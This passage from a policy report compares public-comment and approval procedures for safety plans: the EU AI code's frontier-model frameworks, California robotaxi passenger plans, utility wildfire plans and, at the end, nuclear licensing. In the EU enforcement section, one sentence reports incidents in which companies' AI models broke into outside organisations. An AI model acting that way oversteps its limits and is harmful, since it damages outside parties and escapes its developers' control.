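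The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that its safeguards aren't working. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. The company must also send the updated text to the Office within five business days of confirming it. It could therefore loosen a threshold on a Monday, apply the new version at once and show it to the Office the following Monday. This deadline is shorter than the 30 days that California allows for explaining a material change, but California's explanation is for the public.

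### What the public can read

A signatory must publish a summarised version of its framework, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the framework if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that already meets the code's criteria.

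The company makes each of these judgements first. The publication measure sets no deadline and gives readers no way to challenge a removal. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions on broad grounds, but it would at least start from the framework itself and make the developer justify each cut. For now, these gaps in the EU measure matter less for American companies, because California already makes them publish their frameworks and Europeans can read those. They would matter more for a company that had to deal only with the EU.

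The usual reasons for secrecy apply here, and a company might also be less candid if its rivals could read the document. These reasons justify removing some details, but they don't justify showing readers only a summary of how the company decides that a risk is acceptable.

### Signing, refusing and approval

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, which means less paperwork and more predictable enforcement for them. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

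Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to Khayat, a lawyer at UGGC Avocats. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* described the code as part of a wider dispute in which companies had attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome. The Commission responds that the code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet those already in the Act.

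The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether the code was adequate before companies could rely on it. Both confirmed that it was. That approval covered the general standard, and the code doesn't require a similar one for each company's framework. The company creates the framework, confirms it, uses it and gives the AI Office access to it. The Office can then investigate whether the company is complying, but the company doesn't have to wait for the result before using the framework.

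### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Until its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, the Commission could do little more than ask companies to cooperate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on July 31 that OpenAI had published an account of how its safety work matched the code.

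The Commission can now demand information, test models itself and tell a company to take particular measures. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission could presumably use these powers to make a company strengthen a weak framework, but only after the framework was already in use.

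The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on August 26.) Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, didn't name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked how they protected models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they monitored models after release and how they took account of safety recommendations from outside the company. If the Office published the answers, they could be the best official evidence of whether companies listen to outsiders, since no comment procedure exists for frameworks.

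In October, Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to two incidents in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If it does not, the Office could be unable to act on the kind of failure from which it would learn the most about a framework.

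Outsiders have gained some ways to reach the Office. It has launched a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on others' models and a tool for whistleblowers, which the code's chairs had asked for in 2025. An advisory forum with commercial and non-commercial members held its second meeting on November 16, where the Office briefed it on enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Civil society groups also urged EU leaders that month to back full enforcement. A complaint or a meeting could draw attention to a bad framework, but neither lets outsiders examine a draft before the company adopts it.

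The Commission can also influence frameworks without changing the code's wording. On October 28 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment about who manages risk inside a company. The report includes a detailed checklist for dividing up four responsibilities: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. Companies must describe this division in their frameworks, so the checklist could affect what they write.

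A comment stage for each framework would not involve many documents. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. But they warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model is covered. They also wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people just to do its existing job. Reading and answering comments would require even more staff, or take time away from examining the confidential evidence that only the Office can see.

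The Commission has promised a first review of the code by July 2027. Outsiders could use it to ask for fuller publication or a comment period on individual frameworks. They may have less influence than they had in the original drafting, because the chairs said a review need not be as thorough and the Office has said it may propose a "streamlined" process.

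## Robotaxi passenger safety plans in California

Unlike the American bills and the EU code, California's robotaxi rules let outsiders object to a company's own safety document before it takes effect. A company that wants to charge for rides in driverless cars must file a passenger safety plan with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers as well as utilities. Anyone may protest, the company replies, and paid service can't begin until the CPUC approves. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists six applications up to February 2026. The agency has approved all six, including two in 2023 despite detailed evidence from San Francisco that driverless cars were blocking buses and fire engines.

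### What each agency approves

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The manufacturer tells the DMV what conditions the car is designed to drive in, including the area, types of road, speeds and weather. The DMV issues a permit if satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk of injury or death. The company then needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) set up the programme for granting that permission.

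The passenger safety plan belongs to this later step. In it the company describes how it will:

- reduce the risks of riding without a driver, and of sharing a car with strangers if it offers that;
- respond to dangers inside and outside the car, such as hostile people;
- teach passengers how the service works, and help them find the right car and get in and out safely;
- answer passengers who call during a ride, and deal with complaints;
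- make all of this work for disabled passengers.

The CPUC wanted the public to read these plans. Its *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) quotes its reasoning from 2020 that public review would "enable parties to lend their expertise" and let everyone compare a company's conduct with its plan. But the plans are mostly about passengers. Many of the people who complain about robotaxis are not passengers, and they usually complain about the driving, which is the DMV's responsibility.

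### How a protest works

A company's first application goes to the commissioners for a vote. The company must file an updated plan before making any later change to its service that would materially affect the plan, and staff can approve the update on their own. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* clarified that any change to the hours, area, road types, speeds or weather counts as material. This is much stricter than California's law on AI frameworks, which lets a developer make a material change first and justify it afterwards.

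Anyone may file a protest within 20 days of the application. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the permitted grounds, which come from rules for utility filings:

- the company didn't give proper notice;
- the request would break a law or a CPUC order, or neither authorises it;
- the company's analysis or data contain material errors or omissions;
- the CPUC is already considering the request in a formal proceeding;
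- the request needs a formal hearing or otherwise doesn't suit this procedure;
- the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, unless that argument would reopen an earlier CPUC order.

A protester can't rely on policy objections if the company is following rules the CPUC has already made. So a blind passenger could protest that a plan failed to explain how she would find her car, but not that the CPUC should have required more of every plan. If the commissioners are going to vote, staff publish a draft decision at least 30 days beforehand, and the public can comment again within 20 days.

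Cruise, then owned by General Motors, was the first company to go through the procedure. It applied in November 2021, and Disability Rights California protested. In June 2022 the commissioners let it charge for overnight rides outside the dense centre of San Francisco. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency had objected to the draft decision, saying that Cruise could put an unlimited number of cars on the streets, that staff alone could later approve an expansion into downtown at peak hours, and that the public couldn't easily get the application.

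### The vote of August 10, 2023

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, applied on December 12, 2022 for its first permit to charge for driverless rides. Four days later, Cruise applied to extend its paid service to the whole city at all hours. The 20-day protest periods fell over the holidays, so staff extended them by about a week. When two city agencies asked for more time, staff extended the deadlines again, to January 30 for Waymo and February 1 for Cruise.

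San Francisco's two transport agencies and its Mayor's Office on Disability protested both applications. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, callers to 911 had reported 92 cases of driverless cars, most of them Cruise's, stopping where they shouldn't, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Some blocked buses or light rail trains. Others obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency, ran over a fire hose or drove into an emergency scene.

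The city asked the CPUC to restrict the cars rather than ban them. It wanted the agency to keep them out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow in steps. It also wanted new measures of whether a company was ready for driverless service, with at least 30 days for the public to study the results before each expansion.

The city also distinguished between the two companies. It noted that most of the incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo, though it couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had driven fewer miles. SFMTA credited Waymo with seeking the city's advice for years. A regulator could have used these comments to treat the two applications differently.

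CPUC staff ruled that neither protest was valid, because the arguments rested on policy and would reopen the 2020 decision. They downgraded the protests to "responses". The city still got answers, since the CPUC discussed its main points at some length:

- **Area, hours and fleet size.** The DMV had approved driving throughout the city at all hours, so the CPUC wouldn't set narrower limits.
- **Blocked streets and emergency scenes.** The CPUC agreed that these were hazards but called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its findings.
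- **Injury rates.** The city calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury collisions much more often than human drivers. The CPUC replied that about 790,000 miles was too little driving to support the comparison, and that the city hadn't adjusted for types of road.
- **Secret data.** The CPUC would deal with this in a separate rulemaking.

The CPUC was right about the statistics, but the city could hardly have produced better ones. Cruise had claimed confidentiality for its quarterly reports, so the public saw only redacted versions, and the CPUC didn't require reports on unplanned stops. The agency admitted that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to spot safety problems as they emerged. It approved the applications anyway because the 2020 decision required a complete and reasonable plan but not evidence that a company's cars had performed well.

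Staff published the draft decisions on May 11. Of the 30 timely comments on Cruise's draft, 27 were in favour, including one from Cruise itself and several from disability groups and business associations. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reported that on August 10 the commissioners heard six and a half hours of public comment and approved both applications by three votes to one. They put no limits on area, hours or fleet size. In the CPUC's announcement, Commissioner John Reynolds said that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers, but that he believed they could make roads safer.

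Cruise's application took 237 days. The public could file protests or comments on 67 of those, including extensions, so the comment periods account for well under half of the delay. The longest gap was the 99 days between the end of the protest period and the publication of the draft, though some of that time must have been spent reading the submissions.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

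The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video Cruise first showed DMV officials ended before the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the officials the whole video.

A DMV suspension automatically suspends the CPUC's permission. In November the CPUC also stayed its August approval, and its website still listed the stay in February 2026. By then General Motors had given up on Cruise's robotaxi business.

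San Francisco had not identified the fault that injured the woman in its protest. The city had warned mainly about cars that stopped and wouldn't move, but this car did the worst harm when it moved again after stopping. Even someone who read the passenger safety plan perfectly would probably have missed the problem, because she wasn't a passenger.

Rejecting Cruise's application might not have prevented the collision either. Cruise already had permission to offer free driverless rides throughout the city at any time of day, so the August vote decided where and when it could charge. Cruise would probably have run fewer cars after a refusal, and a complete ban on driverless cars downtown would have kept this car off that street. But it's unclear how much the city's proposed limits would have covered.

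The city's protest came closer to anticipating the problem when it objected that outsiders couldn't check the companies' records and asked for public reports on more kinds of incident. Such reports wouldn't have stopped the car from dragging a person, but they might have made it harder for a company to leave out the most damaging part of a collision, since others would have had something to compare with its account.

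### Waymo's later expansions

Staff decided all of Waymo's later applications, usually much faster:

| Application | Submitted | Approved | Days | Decision by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: overnight service in part of San Francisco | Nov 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 209 | Commissioners |
| Waymo: San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 | Commissioners |
| Cruise: all of San Francisco, all hours | Dec 16, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 237 | Commissioners |
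| Waymo: parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 | Staff |
| Waymo: more of the Peninsula, and San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 | Staff |
| Waymo: 18 counties and a new vehicle | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 | Staff |

Waymo's 2024 application came less than three months after the CPUC stayed Cruise's approval, and it also drew protests. CPUC staff approved it, finding that Waymo had met the requirements of the 2020 decision. Los Angeles's transport department and others asked the commissioners to review the approval, which remained in force during the review. The commissioners upheld it on June 20, 111 days after it took effect. Los Angeles then asked the CPUC for a rehearing.

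San Francisco challenged Waymo's 2023 permit in court and lost. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment* summarises the 2025 ruling. The court held that Waymo had met the requirements of the CPUC's earlier decision and that the agency had acted within its authority.

The 2020 decision therefore determined the result at every later stage. San Francisco had taken part in that proceeding. The SFMTA welcomed the safety plan and the application procedure but later asked for a rehearing, which the CPUC denied in May 2021. The companies didn't begin driverless service in the city until 2022, so the most useful evidence arrived after the CPUC had settled the rules, and a protest against an individual application couldn't reopen them. A law on AI frameworks could have the same problem if it allowed comments on each framework but let the regulator consider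 only whether the framework met a general standard written years earlier.

None of this means the CPUC was wrong to approve Waymo. The company said in August 2026 that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles and had an estimated 94 per cent fewer serious-injury collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). These figures are Waymo's own and don't cover the blocked streets at the centre of San Francisco's complaint.

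San Diego's transit agency, MTS, protested the 2026 expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say, and joined its taxicab committee in arguing that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade. CPUC staff rejected both protests on the same grounds as in 2023.

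But on May 1, well after the protests, staff asked Waymo for more information on how it protected riders during major disruptions and how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo answered two weeks later, and the public had ten days to respond. Staff didn't credit MTS with the question about disruptions and might have asked it anyway. Still, a protest with no formal effect can draw staff's attention to a gap in a plan.

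### Trade secrets

In a separate dispute, Waymo sued the DMV in January 2022 after someone requested the company's permit application under the state's public records law. Waymo wanted to stop the DMV from releasing passages it considered trade secrets, including details of how its cars handled emergencies and when staff would step in remotely. A Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction the next month, so those passages remained secret.

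Companies have a reasonable claim to protect engineering details from competitors. But the secrecy made the division between the two agencies worse for outsiders, who could read and protest passenger safety plans but couldn't see parts of the evidence about driving that the DMV held.

The CPUC has since made some of the data public. It adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed by Commissioner Matthew Baker in September 2026, would go further by making companies in two more of its programmes publish where, when and in what conditions their cars may drive. Tesla argued that this information contained trade secrets. In response, Baker proposed requiring a map and a few basic facts, most of which the DMV already publishes for driverless cars, and keeping the underlying technical information private.

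A company can avoid these requirements if its service doesn't count as autonomous. Tesla has been running a "Robotaxi" service in the Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla uses the same kind of permit as a limousine company, which doesn't require the safety reports that Waymo must file.

### The rules in 2026

In 2023 the CPUC told San Francisco to take its complaints to a rulemaking. Some of those complaints eventually led to new rules from the DMV. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes regulations, adopted in 2026 after public comment, that respond to driverless cars blocking emergency crews and driving into crime scenes. Emergency officials can now order a company to clear an area, and it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law. Companies must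 report more about collisions. The DMV can also impose targeted restrictions on a company when public safety requires them, which resembles what San Francisco had wanted from the CPUC in 2023. Some of the rules were to take effect in stages.

The CPUC is still revising its rules in a proceeding it opened in August 2025. Baker's proposal, which the commissioners could consider from October 8, 2026, would also set the rules for returning to service after a suspension like Cruise's. Once the DMV had restored its permit, the company would have to show CPUC staff that it had fixed the problem, and staff could then let it resume service. Several local branches of the SEIU labour union asked for public input before any reinstatement, but under the proposal the public could protest only if the repairs materially changed the passenger safety plan. A company that had injured a pedestrian could therefore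 fix its software, leave its plan unchanged and resume service without anyone outside the two agencies having a formal chance to object.

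## Electric utilities' wildfire plans in California

California's electric utilities must write plans to prevent their power lines from starting catastrophic wildfires. Each plan needs approval from a regulator, which takes public comment before deciding. These plans resemble AI safety frameworks more than robotaxi passenger plans do, because they deal directly with rare disasters that could destroy whole towns. Some commenters have technical expertise, and the regulator sometimes makes a utility rewrite its plan. But in 2020 it approved the three largest utilities' plans even though it had found serious deficiencies in all of them. Approval also helped protect those companies from the cost of fires they might cause.

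### The laws of 2018 and 2019

Six investor-owned utilities serve much of California, and the three largest are Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. High winds can start fires by pushing branches onto their lines or breaking equipment, and then spread the flames. According to the California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022), electrical power caused about 10 per cent of wildfires from 2016 to 2020 in the areas the state fire agency protects, but those fires accounted for 19 per cent of the acres burned.

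A 2016 law required utilities to file wildfire plans, which the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) only had to review and comment on. Senate Bill 901 strengthened these requirements in 2018. The version in *Cal Pub Util Code § 8386* required the CPUC to accept public comments and approve each plan within three months, unless it gave written reasons for needing longer. In 2019, Assembly Bill 1054 revised the planning process and created a Wildfire Fund to help utilities pay for damage from fires they cause, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 254* (2025). A companion law created a separate regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety).

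Utilities filed their first plans in February 2019, according to Energy Safety's *Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety Approves 2021 Wildfire Mitigation Plan for Pacific* (2021). The CPUC set up a Wildfire Safety Division in January 2020, and its staff and duties moved to Energy Safety in July 2021. The State Auditor treats the division and Energy Safety as one office.

### What a plan contains

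The law lists 23 things that a plan must include. In the current text, published by the legal database Counsel Stack, a utility must:

- rank all the wildfire risks in its territory and what drives them;
- say how it will inspect equipment and clear vegetation;
- explain when it will shut off power in dangerous weather, and how it will protect people who depend on electric medical devices;
- describe how it will strengthen the grid, including where it considered burying lines;
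- estimate what it would cost to avoid one ignition from each risk, or explain why it can't;
- name the people responsible, and say how it will measure progress and correct failures.

A utility's wildfire plan has to connect a judgement about risk to particular work, such as replacing a bare power line with a covered one. This makes the plan easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptably low. An inspector can count the miles of covered line, although the count won't show whether the utility covered the right stretches.

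### From filing to decision

Energy Safety must post a plan for at least two months before deciding whether to approve it. Anyone may comment, and the law doesn't limit comments to listed grounds, unlike the CPUC's rules for robotaxi protests. The office must "consider" the comments, but these provisions don't expressly require it to answer them. It can require changes before it approves the plan.

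San Diego Gas & Electric filed its plan on March 27, 2023 and presented it at a two-day workshop a month later. According to the CPUC, comments from outsiders were due on May 26, 60 days after the filing, and replies were due 11 days later, on June 6. The commenters were the state's wildlife department, the advocacy groups The Utility Reform Network and the Green Power Institute, a citizens' group called the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, and the CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers.

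If the office finds a critical problem, it sends the utility a revision notice. It sent one to PG&E in June 2023, and the public could comment on the revised plan, according to RCRC, an association of rural counties. PG&E had to revise the plan twice, in August and September, according to the CPUC.

PG&E's next plan took even longer. RCRC's *PG&E Releases 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2025) put its cost at $18.875 billion over three years. The main dates come from that account and Energy Safety's *2026-28 Base Wildfire Mitigation Plans (WMP)*:

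| Step | Date | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E files the plan | April 4, 2025 | 0 |
| Energy Safety issues a revision notice | June 27, 2025 | 84 |
| Energy Safety publishes a draft approval | November 26, 2025 | 236 |
| Energy Safety issues its decision | February 5, 2026 | 307 |

Energy Safety (2025) gave the public 30 days to comment on the draft. When PG&E filed, the law still allowed the office three months for the whole review, or longer if it gave written reasons (FindLaw). The 30 days were less than a tenth of the time the review took. If a first round as long as the one in 2023 were added, comments and replies would still fill only about a third of it. The longest stage was the five months between the revision notice and the draft, when PG&E had to rewrite parts of the plan and the office had to review them.

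Energy Safety issued a draft denial of the 2026–2028 plan from Liberty Utilities, a much smaller company, because Liberty had not satisfactorily shown that it could identify and reduce wildfire risk across its system.

### Two disputes about measuring risk

Edison's plan for 2023 to 2025 raised the question of how much weight to give the worst case, which could easily come up over an AI framework too. A utility simulates what might happen if a fire started at a particular place, and the results vary with the weather. It then has to turn those results into a score for comparing places.

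Suppose a utility simulates ten fires at each of two power lines. At the first, nine fires destroy 10 buildings each and one destroys 1,000. At the second, every fire destroys 500. The first line looks twice as dangerous if the utility compares the worst fires, but the second looks more dangerous if it compares the averages, which are 109 buildings per fire for the first line and 500 for the second. A utility with enough money to replace only one line would choose differently depending on the method.

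In its draft decision of August 30, 2023, Energy Safety criticised Southern California Edison for combining maximum values instead of using averages or the full range of probabilities, and listed this as an "area for continued improvement". Edison supported most of the draft but asked for changes to that item in its *Comments on SCE's 2023-2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Draft Decision*. Energy Safety approved the plan, and the CPUC ratified the approval. Both methods have some merit, because an average can hide the one fire that destroys a town and a maximum leaves out how unlikely that fire may be.

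It is unclear whether one of the outside groups first raised this criticism, or whether Edison later changed its model because of it. Similar arguments continued in 2026, when the Mussey Grade Road Alliance filed a brief with the CPUC about how to scale risks.

In its 2025 revision notice to PG&E, Energy Safety objected that the company's plan did not properly represent how it chose its projects. PG&E had told the regulator that it ranked projects by risk per mile, but the tables in its plan didn't match. PG&E responded by reworking its list of the riskiest stretches of line, out of about 11,800 in its model, to show risk per mile of overhead line. Before that change, a careful outside reader of the list could have criticised priorities that PG&E wasn't using.

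The notice cites PG&E's answer to a data request from the regulator, so staff may have found the mismatch without commenters' help. Neither dispute proves that a public comment changed a plan, but both show that the important choices may concern how a company calculates a score, which takes some expertise to argue about.

### Paying for expertise

The Mussey Grade Road Alliance is a group from Ramona, a town near San Diego. The group told the CPUC in a filing that the 2003 Cedar Fire destroyed two-thirds of the homes in its area and that the group has worked on utility wildfire risk at the agency since 2006. Joseph W. Mitchell, Ph.D., prepared its 2026 brief.

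Groups like this can recover some of their costs through intervenor compensation. The CPUC orders a utility to pay a group's reasonable costs, including lawyers and experts, if the group made a substantial contribution to the CPUC's decision and shows that taking part would otherwise cause it significant financial hardship. The utility then recovers the money from its customers. The Public Advocates Office doesn't need this compensation because it is part of the state government.

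Reimbursement helps groups that couldn't otherwise afford specialists. But a group has to do the work first and may not get its money back, since the CPUC decides whether the contribution was substantial enough. A small group without savings might never start. Paying every group in advance would avoid this problem but could fund a lot of useless work.

The CPUC runs the scheme, but Energy Safety is now a separate office. Whether a group could be paid for comments on a wildfire plan may therefore have depended on whether the CPUC counted them as a contribution to its own decision to ratify the plan. If one body took comments on AI frameworks and another controlled the money, the law would need to establish from the start whether those comments qualified for payment. The law could make frontier developers pay, although, unlike utilities, they have no regulated rates through which to pass on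 the cost.

### What a utility gains from approval

Energy Safety must issue a safety certificate to any utility that meets seven requirements, one of which is an approved plan. The others include a safety committee on the board, executive pay that rewards safety, and evidence that the utility is carrying out its current plan.

The certificate affects how much a utility must repay the Wildfire Fund after a fire. A utility in the fund can seek payment for claims above $1 billion in a year, or above the insurance it must carry if that is more. The CPUC later examines whether the utility's costs were just and reasonable. The law presumes that a utility with a valid certificate acted reasonably, and caps what it must repay even if the CPUC finds otherwise. The cap does not apply if the utility acted with conscious or wilful disregard for other people's rights and safety. A utility without a certificate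 must repay the fund in full if its costs were unreasonable.

This gives utilities a reason to write plans and meet the other requirements. The fund was also meant to keep utilities creditworthy so that they could afford the work. But the arrangement makes a weak review more harmful, because a regulator that approves a bad plan also moves the company closer to being shielded from some of the consequences. Approval of an AI framework would have a similar effect if a law used it as evidence that a developer had been careful.

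Approving a plan doesn't settle who pays for the work in it. The CPUC emphasised in 2019 that SB 901 left this to the general rate case, a separate proceeding in which it sets what customers pay. Under the earlier law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8386.4*, approval did require the CPUC to let the utility open an account to track the plan's costs, which the utility could later ask to recover from customers.

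### The State Auditor's report

The State Auditor reported in March 2022 that the 2020 plans from PG&E, Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric each had at least one "Class A" deficiency, the regulator's most serious category. None of the companies explained how it used its risk models to make decisions, so none could show that it was working on the most dangerous parts of its grid. The regulator gave all three plans "conditional approval", a term that doesn't appear in the statute on these plans, and told the companies to file remedies. It found those remedies insufficient but still issued the companies' safety certificates.

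The regulator approved PG&E's 2020 wildfire plan in June of that year, even though the plan didn't explain in enough detail where clearing vegetation was most necessary. In October, a court-appointed monitor reported that in 2019 PG&E had done most of its extra clearing in relatively low-risk parts of its high-threat areas. The company had also inspected about 1,000 transmission towers outside the high-threat areas but done none of its planned enhanced inspections in the highest-threat ones. The regulator noted these concerns when it issued PG&E's certificate, but a company's failure to carry out an earlier plan wasn't grounds for refusing a certificate.

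The same problem appeared the following year. PG&E promised to strengthen 180 miles of line, 80 per cent of it in high-risk areas, places rebuilding after fires, or places where it wanted to reduce power shutoffs. By November 2021 it had done 168 miles, but only 36.5 were in high-risk areas. (That isn't a direct measure of whether PG&E met its target, because the target also counted the other two kinds of place.)

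Energy Safety "strongly" disagreed that it had failed to direct work to the right areas. It said it had used the 2020 plans to establish a baseline, that utilities' risk models had improved greatly since then, and that it had made PG&E revise its 2021 plan before approving it. It argued that demanding a perfect risk model would mean rejecting plans for years, so utilities couldn't be held to the promises in the rejected plans and the improvements over their previous plans would be lost.

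The argument about lost improvements has some force, because clearing trees based on an imperfect model is better than not clearing them. The argument about accountability is weaker. Under the law before 2025, a utility's last approved plan stayed in effect until Energy Safety approved the next one, so a refusal wouldn't have left the utility without commitments. The auditor wanted Energy Safety to refuse approval until a utility had properly explained which work it would do first, not until it had a perfect model.

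Energy Safety rejected that recommendation four times between May 2022 and March 2024, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses*. It said a fixed rule would be too rigid and would stop its experts from using their judgement. The June 2025 revision notice to PG&E gives this argument some support, because the office treated prioritisation as a critical issue when it saw a problem. But a utility whose plan had the same weakness couldn't know in advance that it would have to fix the problem, and a commenter couldn't insist that the office refuse to approve the plan.

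More public comment probably wouldn't have prevented the 2020 approvals, because the regulator's own staff had already found the deficiencies. No rule required the regulator to reject a plan with deficiencies of that kind. A comment stage for AI frameworks would have the same gap if the regulator could agree with a serious objection and approve the framework anyway.

### Fires after approval

The plans didn't bring an obvious early drop in the number of fires. In the areas the state fire agency protects, electrical power caused 297 wildfires in 2018, 304 in 2019 and 335 in 2020. These fires burned 247,000 acres in the first year, 84,000 in the second and 59,000 in the third, but a single windy day can change the acreage enormously.

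In July 2021, power lines started the Dixie Fire in PG&E's territory. It burned 963,000 acres, more than all the electrical fires in the agency's five-year count combined. PG&E's 2021 plan was still under review, so its approved plan was the one from 2020. Its certificate was probably also valid, since the regulator issued it after the monitor's October 2020 report and certificates last about a year. By September 2021, PG&E expected to recover $150 million from the Wildfire Fund for the fire.

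The Eaton Fire destroyed homes in Edison's territory in January 2025, about ten weeks after Energy Safety approved the company's plan for that year. Supporters of new legislation warned that claims from the fire could empty the fund.

Stricter reviews might not have prevented either fire. California's weather was becoming more dangerous, and utilities had tens of thousands of miles of bare line that no plan could replace quickly. Still, the Dixie Fire showed how much could depend on a certificate the regulator issued despite a warning about the company's work.

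### Confidential grid data

The public can read the plans on Energy Safety's website, but can't always read every attachment in full. PG&E's April 2024 filing includes a document and a spreadsheet whose file names mark them as redacted. Both appear to be part of PG&E's answers to the regulator's requests for improvements the year before, so an outsider couldn't fully check those answers.

A detailed map of weak points in the grid could help an attacker. But commenters also need to know where the work would happen, and the auditor's main complaint was that plans didn't show this. A public version could give the risk ranking and the number of miles in each area without the exact location of every piece of equipment. AI developers could similarly publish the type and difficulty of the tasks in their cyber tests while withholding working attacks.

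### The changes of 2025

Senate Bill 254 rewrote the procedure in September 2025. Utilities must now file a full plan at least once every four years. Under the current statute, as published by Counsel Stack, Energy Safety has nine months to decide on a plan and can extend that deadline if it explains why in writing. The latest review of PG&E's plan would have missed the nine-month deadline too, by about a month.

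The law also ties the plans more closely to their cost. From January 2027, a utility must file a preliminary plan before or alongside the filings that lead to its general rate case. The CPUC then decides how much of the work customers should pay for. Within 45 days of that decision, the utility must send Energy Safety a revised plan that fits the budget, and the office has two months to approve it, according to Counsel Stack.

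A rate case gives consumer groups a chance to challenge a plan's spending as well as its safety measures. They have more reason to look for waste because utilities normally earn a return for shareholders on what they build, though SB 254 denies the large utilities that return on another $6 billion of wildfire spending. But if the CPUC cuts the budget, the final plan could differ a good deal from the one the public commented on. The rule requiring two months of public posting applies to plans filed under a different section of the law, so it may not cover the revised version.

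Checking whether a utility has carried out its plan will still be slow. The utility must report on its 2027 work by April 2028, an independent evaluator reports by July, and Energy Safety has until October 2029 to finish its review. The auditor had recommended that the state withhold a safety certificate unless the latest completed review found that the utility had substantially carried out its plan. The Legislature hadn't acted on this by October 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses*, and the Senate committee's analysis of SB 254 doesn't mention such a change.

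## Public hearings in nuclear power licensing

People who object to a new nuclear reactor in the United States can not only send in comments, as Californians do on wildfire plans, but also become parties to the case, put evidence before a panel of judges and appeal if they lose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, says on its website that this hearing is "integral" to its decisions. But taking part requires a personal stake, a specific technical objection and a good deal of money, and most objections fail before anyone hears evidence on them. Hearings have uncovered some faults. The evidence that they caused the long delays in building reactors is weaker, though in November 2026 the NRC set strict new deadlines for hearings.

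### How an outsider contests a licence

Suppose a company applies to build a reactor beside a river, and a local group thinks a flood could disable the backup generators. Once the NRC accepts the application for review, it invites requests for a hearing through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

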